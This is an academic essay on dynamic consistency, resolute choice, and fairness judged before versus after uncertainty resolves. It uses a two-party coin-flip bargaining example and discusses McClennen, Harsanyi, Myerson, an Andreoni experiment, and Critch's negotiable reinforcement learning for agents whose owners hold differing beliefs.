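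A myopic chooser enters, planning to gamble, but then takes the $2,400. Staying out would have given them the same chances with a dollar more in every case. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and stays out, which avoids that loss but gives up the prospect they liked best. A resolute chooser gets that prospect by entering and gambling as planned.

McClennen also worked out which principle each kind of chooser has to give up. Myopic choosers give up dynamic consistency. Sophisticated choosers give up the principle that choosing a whole plan at once is no different from choosing it one step at a time. A sophisticated Ann and Ben would choose the agreement if they could select a whole plan by pressing a single button before the flip, but without the button they wait. Resolute choosers give up separability, the principle that you should make a later decision as you would if you faced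 it with no history. If Ben faced the heads problem with no history, he would hold out for an even lottery. As a resolute chooser, he lets Ann have her prize because of their agreement.

McClennen (1993) applied similar reasoning to social rules in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. People often gain from a rule only if they treat it as a real constraint. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they can treat it only as a maxim, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome, which for Ann and Ben is 2.75 each.

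The gambler's preferences before the 66% risk conflict with those after it, and the gambler's plan works without anyone else's cooperation. Ben, however, is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no such conflict, and resoluteness helps him only if Ann's concession after tails depends on his concession after heads. McClennen's argument therefore needs the same link between Ann's and Ben's policies as updateless decision theory does.

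### Do lost chances still count?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a different reason for rejecting separability. He argued that a risk someone has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The gambler who has survived the 66% chance of getting nothing can still include it when comparing the options. They are then comparing the same prospects as at the start, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, and they still prefer to gamble.

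Lotito considers Machina's view substantially equivalent to resolute choice, though the two describe the gambler's state of mind differently. McClennen's gambler sticks to a plan they would otherwise abandon, whereas Machina's has no temptation to overcome, because the risk they ran is part of what they now care about.

Ben's utilities are defined so that he can't reason this way about his own prospects. His preferences satisfy independence, so a lost chance of 10 doesn't affect how much he wants 0.5. But he and Ann can use the argument when they decide together. Suppose they apply Nash's rule again after heads, but still count the half chance of tails, where Ben would have won for certain. If Ann now gets her prize with probability q, her expected utility over the whole flip is 5q and Ben's is 5 + 0.5(1 − q). The product is largest when q is 1, so Ann gets her prize. Counted this way, Ben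 has already received an even chance of 10 under the agreement. If they leave out tails, the rule gives an even lottery again.

Hammond's consequentialism rules this out. On his view, you should choose an act only for its consequences, and nothing Ben does after heads can affect what happens after tails. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, gave an example that shows the appeal of this position. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a fixed prize. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 you announce what you would choose if you drew a white ball, at 9.00 you draw one, and at 9.05 you choose.

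Raiffa asked whether your choice at 9.05 should depend on what the orange prize would have been, and whether your announcement at 8.55 should differ from your choice. If you answer no to both, as is tempting, your announcement can't depend on the orange prize either, which is what independence requires. Many people's preferences violate independence because they would take the certain million if orange also paid a million, but gamble if orange paid nothing. Machina in effect answers yes to the first question. Hammond formalized the opposite answer, arguing that consequentialism and a consistency condition together imply the independence axiom.

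If the tails prize is like the orange prize, Ben should ignore it after heads. But Hammond's principle doesn't support bargaining again as clearly as this suggests. As *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* points out, the principle also implies that choosing a plan all at once and choosing it step by step should lead to the same result. In Hammond's words, "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of what people do. As a pair, Ann and Ben violate this if they would press the button for the agreement but hold even lotteries without it.

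Ann and Ben could satisfy every part of the principle by maximising U1 + U2 at each point. They would then give Ann her prize after heads even if the problem had no history, so they would need neither resolve nor Machina's lost chances. But this describes what the pair should do to act like one consistent agent. Ben has his own utility function and still has to decide whether to go along.

### The toxin puzzle

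A story by the philosopher Gregory Kavka raises a problem for resolute choice. As told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would already be in your account by then. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

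Most people would happily accept a day of illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see this at midnight, you will expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something you are confident you won't do.

Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person can get the money by forming the intention to drink the toxin and then drinking it. In their view, being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, which doesn't always mean choosing the best act on each occasion. Someone who can stick to a plan worth adopting ends up a million dollars richer than someone who can't. Many people find it absurd that drinking the toxin could be rational once the intention has been formed, and see this as a reason to reject the theory.

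Even if it is rational to drink the toxin, Ben's case is harder. The drinker gets ill but is still far better off than if they had never made the plan. If Ben keeps the agreement after heads, he gets nothing, whereas he would have had 0.5 if he had never made it. So a defence of resoluteness based on how the plan turned out could justify drinking the toxin, but not keeping Ben's agreement. That would need a defence based on how good the plan was in advance.

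The philosopher Michael Bratman's more moderate theory also doesn't seem to explain why Ben should keep the agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that we should ask how we will feel about our choices once the plan is complete. This works well for someone saving for retirement who is tempted to spend each contribution on a treat, because they will regret it later if they always give in. But if Ben gets 0.5 by bargaining again and Ann never has a chance to retaliate, it is not clear what he would regret.

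### Does a past plan have authority?

Brian Hedden gives the most general reason for denying that Ben's earlier choice binds him. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that, for purposes of rational evaluation, your relationship to yourself at another time is not importantly different from your relationship to another person. In his book *Reasons without Persons*, he adds that how you are at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of you now. According to Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, one of the two central claims of Hedden's book is that all requirements of rationality concern a single time.

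On this view, once the coin lands heads, Ben's earlier self is like another person who made a plan for him. The plan may be good evidence about what to do, for instance if the earlier Ben thought more carefully. But the later Ben knows how the coin landed and the earlier Ben didn't, so it makes little sense for the later Ben to defer to the earlier one on this point.

This view doesn't imply that Ben should break his word, however. He may care now about being honest, about Ann, or about how his conduct would look as part of the story of his life, and he can act on these concerns. His earlier judgment that the agreement was best would matter only because of something he now believes or wants. If he cares enough about keeping his word, the 0 and 0.5 in the example don't describe his utilities correctly.

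Hedden's position also conflicts with the usual rule for updating beliefs, because under that rule your new beliefs should depend partly on your old ones. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that we should keep such rules and give up the doctrine that your beliefs should depend only on your present evidence, a doctrine he attributes to Hedden among others. In one of his cases, you build an exact copy of yourself and your surroundings. If you then rely only on your present evidence, which the copy shares, you become unsure whether you are the original, and so whether you ever went to school.

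Someone can exploit this. Before you build the copy, they sell you a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if you went to school. Afterwards, when you think the chance is only about one half, they buy it back for $0.60. You have lost $0.30 without learning anything you had earlier considered relevant. Schwarz concludes that you should keep your original belief. He treats rules about belief as partial instructions for building an ideal agent, which cover what the agent would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

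That is a good argument against the view that earlier beliefs never matter, but it doesn't show that earlier plans bind us. Ben keeps all his information when he learns that the coin landed heads, and the usual updating rule leads him to give tails a probability of zero.

### A good plan that you shouldn't carry out

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a case where one form of causal decision theory makes it rational to choose a plan but not to carry it out. The case, adapted from one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides what to put in a closed box based on what she foresees you will do.

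Here the open box is empty. The closed box contains $100 if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. You may toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. She can foresee that you will toss it but not how it will land. Before anyone looks in the closed box, you must bet on whether she correctly foresaw how many boxes you took. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that she was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that she was wrong.

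| Plan | If she foresaw one box | If she foresaw two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet she was right | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss, bet she was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Suppose you have to choose a whole plan at once. If you settle on taking one box, or on taking two, you can be sure that she foresaw it, and you would do better to take the other number and bet that she was wrong. The only plan you wouldn't then have reason to change is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. She is equally likely to have foreseen either number, so that plan is worth $75 on average.

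If you decide one step at a time, you can take one box and be sure it contains $100. You then know that she foresaw this, so you bet that she was right and end up with $125. The plan you should have chosen is therefore not the one you should carry out, and you do better without the power to choose both steps together. Schwarz explains that having this power is bad news about the box, since it leaves only an even chance that the $100 is there.

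The premise that you could rationally carry out any plan you could rationally choose fails for "best-equilibrium" causal decision theory. This theory tells you to choose the best of the options that would still maximise expected utility once you had settled on them. A more permissive version allows any such option, so it lets you carry out the plan to toss the coin.

In a second case, best-equilibrium theory has you abandon a plan halfway. You can press or leave each of two buttons in turn. Pressing both, for $10, is the only plan that is still best when the predictor expects you to follow it. If the predictor expected you to press only the first, you would get $12 for doing so but $15 for pressing neither, so you couldn't settle on that plan at the start. Once you have pressed the first button, you can no longer get the $15, and stopping there for $12 becomes the best choice.

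In these cases, only one person is choosing and no outside news arrives between the steps, so they don't show that Ben should break the agreement. But they do mean that someone who defends keeping it can't assume that whatever was rational to plan is rational to do, and has to explain why that principle holds for Ben.

### Binding yourself, becoming reliable, and acting

People often confuse three claims. The first is that it is rational for Ben to bind himself before the flip if Ann will do the same. All of the theories discussed here, including Hammond's and Hedden's, can accept this, because a penalty for backing out would still give Ben a reason to concede after the coin lands heads. Odysseus bound himself in advance when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. People who don't trust themselves to save can bind themselves by signing up for automatic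 pension payments.

It may also be rational for Ben to become someone who keeps such agreements even when there is no penalty for breaking them. This depends on whether Ann can recognise that kind of person, as in the calculation for constrained maximisers. But having good reason to acquire a disposition doesn't make every act that comes from it rational. In a story by Derek Parfit, it is rational for a man to take a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. A robber is threatening to shoot the man's children unless he opens his safe. After taking the drug, the man irrationally begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave.

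The further claim is that after heads, with no penalty and nothing more to gain, it is rational for Ben to let Ann have her prize. Gauthier and McClennen accept this kind of claim because they judge acts by the way of deliberating that produced them. Anthony DiGiovanni resists it in an essay against dynamic consistency, arguing that it may be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that being updateless is rational, even if it isn't rational to act that way later. He adds that this justification is missing when there was no earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. Ann and Ben do have earlier selves who wanted to bind them, so they have good reason to want to be reliable. But whether Ben's concession is rational depends on whether we judge it by its remaining consequences or by the policy it belongs to. The gain of 2.25 before the flip doesn't determine which standard is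 right.

The disagreement matters in practice, as the toxin puzzle shows. Suppose Ben believes that conceding after heads would be irrational, and he always does what he believes to be rational. He then can't sincerely intend to concede, and if Ann can tell, she has no reason to concede after tails. He can still get the 5 by signing a binding contract, or by having habits stronger than his opinions about rationality. Without either, he gets it only if he thinks, when the time comes, that keeping the agreement is right.

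## Should fairness be judged before or after the coin lands?

With μ at 1, heads leaves Ann with 10 and Ben with nothing. Even if Ben has good reason to keep the agreement, he might complain that it is unfair. Ann can reply that it treated them both alike, since each had an even chance of 10. Welfare economists have argued since the 1960s about whether to judge fairness by results, as Ben does, or by people's prospects beforehand, as Ann does. Much of the argument concerns a theorem that supports fixed weights.

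### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Harsanyi, whose veil of ignorance came up earlier, published the theorem in 1955. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its assumptions. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. So do the preferences of a "social observer", who ranks the same lotteries on everyone's behalf. The observer also respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. For two people, it follows that the observer maximises

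W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b

where a₁ and a₂ are positive. Dropping the constant b and dividing by a₁ gives U1 + μU2, with μ equal to a₂/a₁.

If Ann's expected utility is the same in two lotteries, and so is Ben's, the observer must be indifferent between the lotteries. W therefore depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, Ann's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities in the two, and Ben's is the average of his. W must average in the same way, because the observer also maximises expected utility. The only functions of two numbers that always do this are weighted sums plus a constant, so W must have that form.

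Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities describe people's choices among lotteries, and that the axioms do not make them a measure of how well off people are. His objection does not refute the formula, which has a single μ.

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that the observer maximises expected utility. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it. One policy gives it to the first person after heads and to the second after tails. Another gives it to the first person either way. The sum of expected utilities is 1 under both policies, so an observer who weighs the two people equally is indifferent. Diamond thought the first policy was clearly better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". (Robert Strotz, who raised the problem of the inconsistent consumer, had published much the same example some years before.)

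The observer's indifference is a serious fault, because breaking the tie in favour of the coin works only when the sums are exactly equal. If the prize is worth 1.01 to the first person and 1 to the second, giving it to the first person for certain has a sum of 1.01 and tossing for it has a sum of 1.005, so the observer must refuse to toss. Someone who wanted the toss for the sake of fairness would hardly give it up for a gain of 0.005.

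Harsanyi replied that the observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that the example leaves out an earlier "great lottery of life", which settled who is the first person and who is the second. If we include that lottery, everyone had the same chances under both policies. Mongin and Pivato take this second reply more seriously, but they note that one can resist it by denying that a lottery over who you are should obey the same axioms as a lottery over what happens to you.

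When the coin is fair, Ann and Ben's agreement gives each of them an even chance of the large prize, so Diamond's objection does not apply. It does apply to the same μ when heads has a probability of 95%, because Ann then has a 95% chance of the large prize and a weighted sum includes no penalty for unequal chances.

### One treat and two children

Machina's example of a mother with two children and one treat shows what a preference for fair coin tosses commits someone to. She can't divide the treat, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. After her daughter wins the toss, her son points out that, by her own preferences, she would do better to toss again. In the version told in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), she answers that he has had his chance.

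If she ignored past tosses, she would have to accept her son's argument after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. She avoids this by counting the chance her son has already had. Machina defends this way of treating past risks.

After heads, Ben is in the son's position, and his request for an even lottery is a request for another toss. Ann has a better reason to refuse than the mother does, because she and Ben would each lose 2.25 in expectation if they always held a second lottery. If the mother always tossed twice and went by the second toss, the habit would be pointless but harmless, since each child would still have an even chance of the treat.

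In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) changed Harsanyi's axioms to allow the mother's preference. The product of the two children's expected utilities is a simple quadratic function that fits her preference. If the treat is worth 1 to either child, the product is 1/4 for the toss and 0 for giving the treat to one child outright. Nash's rule maximises the same product, so it has the same difficulty about what to do after the toss.

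### Equal prospects or equal results

Mongin and Pivato distinguish two versions of egalitarianism. An ex ante egalitarian assesses how equal people's expected utilities are. An ex post egalitarian assesses how equal people's utilities are in each state, then averages these assessments over the states.

Judging fairness before the flip and judging it after can favor different plans, even when everyone affected prefers the same one. In one of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a fair coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 81 and which gets 9. Under an alternative plan, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 from the first plan and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first, and so does an ex ante egalitarian. Suppose an ex post egalitarian scores each result by adding the square roots of the utilities, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to the person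 with less. However the coin lands, the first plan scores 9 + 3 = 12 and the second scores 8 + 5 = 13, so this egalitarian chooses the second plan, which both people consider worse.

Knowing μ is not enough to apply these standards to (10, 0). Sen pointed out that Diamond's objection requires us to compare how well off two people are, whereas adding utilities requires comparing only their gains and losses. Ben's 0 means that he gains nothing from the deal, so if he was much richer than Ann to begin with, (10, 0) may make them more equal. We therefore assume that they started equally well off and that a unit of utility means the same for both.

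An ex ante egalitarian approves of the agreement, because no policy gives Ann and Ben higher equal prospects than 5 each. An ex ante egalitarian who still counts the whole flip after heads, as the mother does, also considers (10, 0) fair. An ex post egalitarian considers (10, 0) very unequal, and would have said so before the flip. The curved frontiers, on which Ann and Ben can divide things finely, show that what this person would choose instead depends on how strongly they care about equality.

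| What the rule maximises | Ann after heads | Ben after heads | Each expects before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 9.95 | 0.10 | 5.02 |
| Sum of square roots, in each state | 9.07 | 0.42 | 4.75 |
| The lower utility, in each state | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Maximising the square roots is equivalent to setting μ to about 4.6 after heads and 0.22 after tails. The ex post egalitarian therefore moves the weight towards whoever was unlucky, and we have seen that both parties lose in expectation when the weight moves this way. They lose about 5% with square roots, and 80% if only the worse-off person counts.

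When the frontiers are straight lines, Ben's complaint is harder to defend on these grounds. Every deal between the two ends is a lottery that leaves one person with a prize and the other with nothing. The lower utility is 0 whoever wins, so an egalitarian who looks only at the worse-off person's final result has no reason to hold a lottery. Comparing square roots favours giving Ann her prize for certain, since √10 is more than √1. Ben's request for an even lottery therefore rests on equal prospects, and he has to explain why prospects should be equal just after the flip when they were already equal just before it.

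Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, shows that an egalitarian who judges afresh after a disaster can reverse their earlier plan. Two people face a 5% risk of disaster. Without a disaster, one gets 500 and the other 1,000. After a disaster, they get 1,000 and 400, or 500 each if the government pays relief. An egalitarian who wants to raise the lower expected utility plans to pay no relief, because the first person then expects 525 instead of 500. Once the disaster has happened, the same egalitarian decides to pay relief, because the second person would otherwise get only 400.

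Ex post egalitarians can be dynamically consistent, because they would have planned the relief from the start and then provided it. But they must sometimes override what people want before the outcome is known. Prettenthaler concludes that a society that gives priority to the worst-off victims cannot fully respect its members' preferences about risk.

### When the timing of an agreement matters

Harsanyi assumed that the observer maximises expected utility, an assumption Diamond rejected. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, arrived at fixed weights by asking instead whether it matters when people make a social choice.

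Let S be the feasible set after heads, T the feasible set after tails, and λ the probability of heads. A rule F picks one point from any such set. The sets are convex, and they are also comprehensive, meaning that if a pair of utilities is feasible then so is any lower pair. If the parties plan for both results before the flip, the expected utilities they can reach form the set λS + (1 − λ)T, which contains every average of a point from S and a point from T. A rule is linear if

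F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T)

for all such sets and probabilities. The left-hand side is what the parties expect if they apply the rule before the flip, and the right-hand side is what they expect if they wait. A rule is concave if the left-hand side is at least as large as the right for each party, so that nobody loses by agreeing early.

Myerson's first theorem shows that a linear rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal point must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem. The second theorem keeps Pareto-optimality, weakens linearity to concavity, and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options are removed. A rule that meets these conditions must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule here fixes a scale for each party and picks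 the highest feasible point where their scaled utilities are equal.

The swap between Ann and Ben explains the first theorem. Suppose the rule's choice from S fits only one weight and its choice from T fits only a smaller one. Then some policy is better for both parties than λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T). But a linear rule chooses exactly this average from the grand game, which contradicts the assumption that its choices are Pareto-optimal. So for any two problems, some weight must fit both choices. If we write each weight as the second party's share of the total, the weights that fit a given choice form a closed interval between 0 and 1. Since every two of these intervals overlap, they all share a point, and that point is the fixed weight.

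If Ann and Ben use a μ of 1 and Ben asks to apply the same rule again after heads, the result is still (10, 0). He can get more only by proposing a different rule. Prettenthaler describes linearity as the equivalence of ex ante and ex post evaluation, and notes that it is a stronger requirement than dynamic consistency, which the ex post egalitarian in the disaster example also met.

A concave rule may give different answers before and after the flip. If Ann and Ben always equalise their utilities, they get 5 each by agreeing early. If they wait until after the flip, they need a lottery that gives whoever could win the large prize a one-in-eleven chance of it, and each gets 0.91. Myerson accepted that timing can change the choice under such a rule, but argued that it "would never be a cause for dispute", since everyone does at least as well by planning ahead. That is true before the flip,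 but after heads Ben can get 0.91 instead of nothing by asking to apply the rule again, so the parties still need a reason to keep their plan.

Prettenthaler also questions whether this kind of rule should be called egalitarian. In an example of Myerson's, two people can either have 4 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The rule selects the toss because each then expects 5. Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result equitable.

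### An early agreement that makes Ann worse off

Nash's rule is neither linear nor concave, since it can make an early agreement worse for one party, as in the earlier example with a single prize after heads. A simpler case lets us compare it with other rules. Suppose a fair coin gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.1 after heads, with nothing to trade, and gives them 2 to divide after tails. If they wait, Nash's rule divides the 2 equally, so before the flip Ann expects 1 and Ben expects 0.55. Now suppose they apply the rule before the flip, and each gets 0 if they don't agree. Their expected utilities add up to 1.55 however they divide the 2, so the rule maximizes the product by giving each an expected 0.775. Ben then gets 1.45 of the 2 after tails, and Ann expects 0.225 less than if they had waited.

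Here is what other rules do with the same problem. Where a rule leaves a tie, the table takes the point halfway along it.

| Rule | Ann, if they wait | Ben, if they wait | Ann, if they agree early | Ben, if they agree early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Relative utilitarian | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Equal utilities | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
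| Plain sum | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Perles-Maschler | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Under the rule that equalises utilities, both people gain by agreeing early, but only because waiting wastes so much utility. If they wait and the coin lands heads, Ann has to throw away 0.9 to match Ben's utility.

The plain sum is linear only if the parties break ties suitably. Every division of the 2 has the same sum, and choosing the midpoint of the tied points gives the same result whether the parties agree before or after the flip. But if they chose the most equal of the tied points, they would get (1, 0.55) by waiting and 0.775 each by agreeing early. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows exactly which tie-breaking rules are compatible with linearity for two parties.

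The relative utilitarian solution is the worst for Ann, although its derivation from dynamic consistency relies on a weak form of linearity. In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, this condition replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's axioms. It can't apply to every pair of problems, because the solution rescales utilities to fit each problem, which changes μ from one problem to the next.

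Perles and Maschler's solution avoids such losses because it is superadditive, meaning that F(S + T) is at least F(S) + F(T) for each party. It also doesn't depend on the units of utility, so applying superadditivity to λS and (1 − λ)T gives Myerson's concavity. His second theorem does not apply to it because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The solution can be found by moving two points towards each other from opposite ends of the frontier. The length of each small step is the square root of the product of what one party gains and the other loses, and the solution is where the points meet after covering equal distances.

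On a straight frontier they meet in the middle, which gives (1, 0.55) in this example. In the earlier example, where heads has a probability of 95%, they meet at (5, 0.95), and Ann and Ben each get 0.225 more than they would by waiting. But the rule isn't linear. With the fair coin, it gives (5, 5) before the flip and an even lottery if Ann and Ben apply it again after heads, so Ben is as tempted to reopen the agreement as he was under Nash's rule.

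### What people do when they can revise

Andreoni and colleagues tested how people judge fairness before and after news arrives, in an experiment with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. Each participant helped divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. A computer had already assigned 10 of the tickets, for instance 8 to the first family and 2 to the second, and the participant assigned the other 10. The experimenters then drew one ticket, and the family that held it received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. Participants saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

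Most participants first evened out the overall chances, splitting their tickets 2–8 if the computer had split its own 8–2. In some rounds the experimenters then announced whether the winning ticket was the computer's or the participant's. If it was the participant's, the participant got an unexpected chance to reassign their tickets before learning which one had won.

The 71 people who had seen only ordinary rounds before this revised 68% of their choices, and 79% of them revised at least one. Most revisions were to a 5–5 split. Across the four main groups (239 people), the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances at first and then switch to 5–5, in 44% of cases. In another 17%, people equalised the overall chances and did not revise their choice. Experience did not make the switch less common.

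Andreoni and colleagues call the 5–5 split "ex post fair", but the winner is still unknown at that point, so the split equalises the families' chances a second time, as another toss by the mother would. Switching to it also undoes the original aim of equal overall chances. If the computer gave all its tickets to the first family, a participant who gives 10 to the second and later changes to 5–5 leaves the first family with a 75% chance of winning overall.

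People who regarded this as a lapse should have wanted to prevent it. To test this, the experimenters let another 72 people experience revisions for four rounds, then offered them a way to commit in advance to not revising. They chose to commit 41% of the time and to stay flexible 30% of the time, and the rest of the time they said they didn't care. The share of choices they revised fell from 65% to 37%.

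The people who committed were mostly not the ones who needed self-control, even though choosing commitment looks like a demand for it. Participants who had never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid having to confirm their choices. Those who had switched from equal overall chances to 5–5 at both opportunities chose it only 17% of the time, and chose to stay flexible more than half the time. When people kept the option to revise, they used it 85% of the time.

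In a further test, 46 people had to say, before any news, how they would assign their tickets if the winning ticket was among them. They asked for a 5–5 split in 57% of cases and kept the overall chances equal in only 16%. They chose in advance, so they can't have been changing their minds in response to the news. Andreoni and colleagues think most participants were following a simple rule, to treat the families equally in whatever decision they face, and saw no conflict between the results. Several explained their revisions by saying they had used the same reasoning as before.

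The experiment is good evidence that Ben's request for an even lottery will strike many people as fair, including people who found the original agreement fair. That matters if Ann and Ben need outsiders to support the agreement. The experiment is weaker evidence about how Ann and Ben would behave, because the participants had nothing to win or lose and had made no promise to either family. Reassigning the tickets also only moved chances from one family to the other, whereas in the coin example, a habit of evening things out once the result is known gives both sides worse prospects before the flip.

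The popularity of the switch also doesn't show that it is right. Andreoni and colleagues say they are studying the criteria people use, not proposing criteria for judging whether a choice is ethical. They also leave open whether participants would defend their rule on reflection or had not worked out how it affects the overall odds. Someone who assigns the tickets 2–8 and then 5–5 has endorsed two conflicting standards, and we can't tell from those choices which one they ought to give up.

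## What if the parties disagree about the odds or already hold private information?

So far, Ann and Ben have agreed that the coin is fair and have had the same information about it. The proof that an efficient policy has a single weight relies on those shared odds. Suppose instead that Ann gives heads a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. They have discussed it, and each knows the other's estimate, but neither will change their own.

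### A weight that follows the better prediction

Andrew Critch worked out the efficient policies for such parties in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which imagines two players who build one machine to act for both. Let p_j be the probability that Ann gives to state j and q_j the probability that Ben gives to it. Before the news, each of them judges a policy by their own probabilities, so the sum to maximise is

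Σ p_j a_j + μ Σ q_j b_j = Σ p_j (a_j + μ(q_j/p_j)b_j)

There is still one term for each state, but Ben's weight in state j is now μ times q_j/p_j. Critch proved the general version for machines that make many observations and take many actions. After any observation o, a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each party's expected utility, calculated from that party's own beliefs, by the party's initial weight times the probability the party gave to o. When the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weight stays constant.

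With μ = 1, Ben's relative weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 after heads and 0.8/0.2 = 4 after tails. If they toss the coin repeatedly and each keeps the same odds for every toss, these factors multiply, so three heads in a row would cut Ben's weight to 1/64.

With the original prizes and straight frontiers, the shift does not change what they do. Both weights lie between 0.1 and 10, so they still choose the larger prize each time, and each of them now expects 8 instead of 5. On the curved frontiers, Ann gets 9.997 after heads, only slightly more than the 9.950 she got before.

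Ann and Ben still settle everything before the flip, so they keep their original agreement and Ben can't ask for new terms after heads. They choose a μ of 1 and a rule that uses the odds they state then to turn the result into a weight. After heads, Critch's rule lowers Ben's weight to 0.25 because his prediction was wrong, whereas bargaining again under Nash's rule would raise it to 10 to make up for his bad luck.

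Ann and Ben have no mutually beneficial swap left here, even though their weights differ. In the earlier case, differing weights meant they had missed one. Suppose that, starting from weights of 0.25 and 4 on smooth frontiers, Ben receives a little more utility, d, after heads and gives up a little, e, after tails. By his odds he gains 0.2d − 0.8e. Ann gives up 0.25d after heads and receives 4e after tails, so by her odds she gains 0.8e − 0.2d. Any gain for one is therefore an equal loss for the other.

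*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simulation in which the weight shifted between two owners of a robot moving around a grid. One owner wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would fail. In a world where every move succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The owner of goal 2 had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the owner of goal 1 had given it a probability of 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the owner of goal 1, who had thought this impossible, immediately lost all weight.

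Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each step. The owner of goal 2 remained hopeful until the robot changed course, when the owner's expected reward dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues note that an owner in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017) similarly suggest in *Servant of Many Masters* that contracts between people with different beliefs tend to contain hidden bets. They think making the bets explicit could help people reach agreement, as long as the losers still honour the contract.

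### Both of them expect to win the bet

The bet is easier to see when the coin doesn't affect what is available. Suppose Ann and Ben have a prize worth 10 to divide whichever way the coin lands. If they agreed on the odds and μ were 1, every division would have the same weighted sum. Because they disagree, Critch's rule gives Ann the whole prize after heads and Ben the whole prize after tails. Each expects 8 from this bet, compared with 5 from an even split.

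Together they expect 16 from a prize of 10, so they can't both be right. If the coin's real chance of heads is h, the bet is worth 10h to Ann and 10(1 − h) to Ben, and at most one of these is more than 5.

In this case the bet only moves the prize around, and in Critch's example it also lowers the total value. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see it as green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from halving it. But two halves are worth 40 in total, and a whole cake is worth only 30. Alice gains from the bet on average only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so at least one of them is wrong to expect a gain.

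No fixed weight leads to this bet. Halving the cake is best for any μ between 1/2 and 2. Below that range Alice gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and above it Bob does. The ties at 1/2 and 2 don't produce the bet either, because neither allows the whole cake to go to Alice in one case and to Bob in the other.

Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". People prefer the same plan, but only because they hold conflicting beliefs about it. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want it to be open to the wider world, others want it to be isolated, and each group believes that leaving will bring about what it wants. A government that left because of their unanimous vote would be certain to disappoint some of them.

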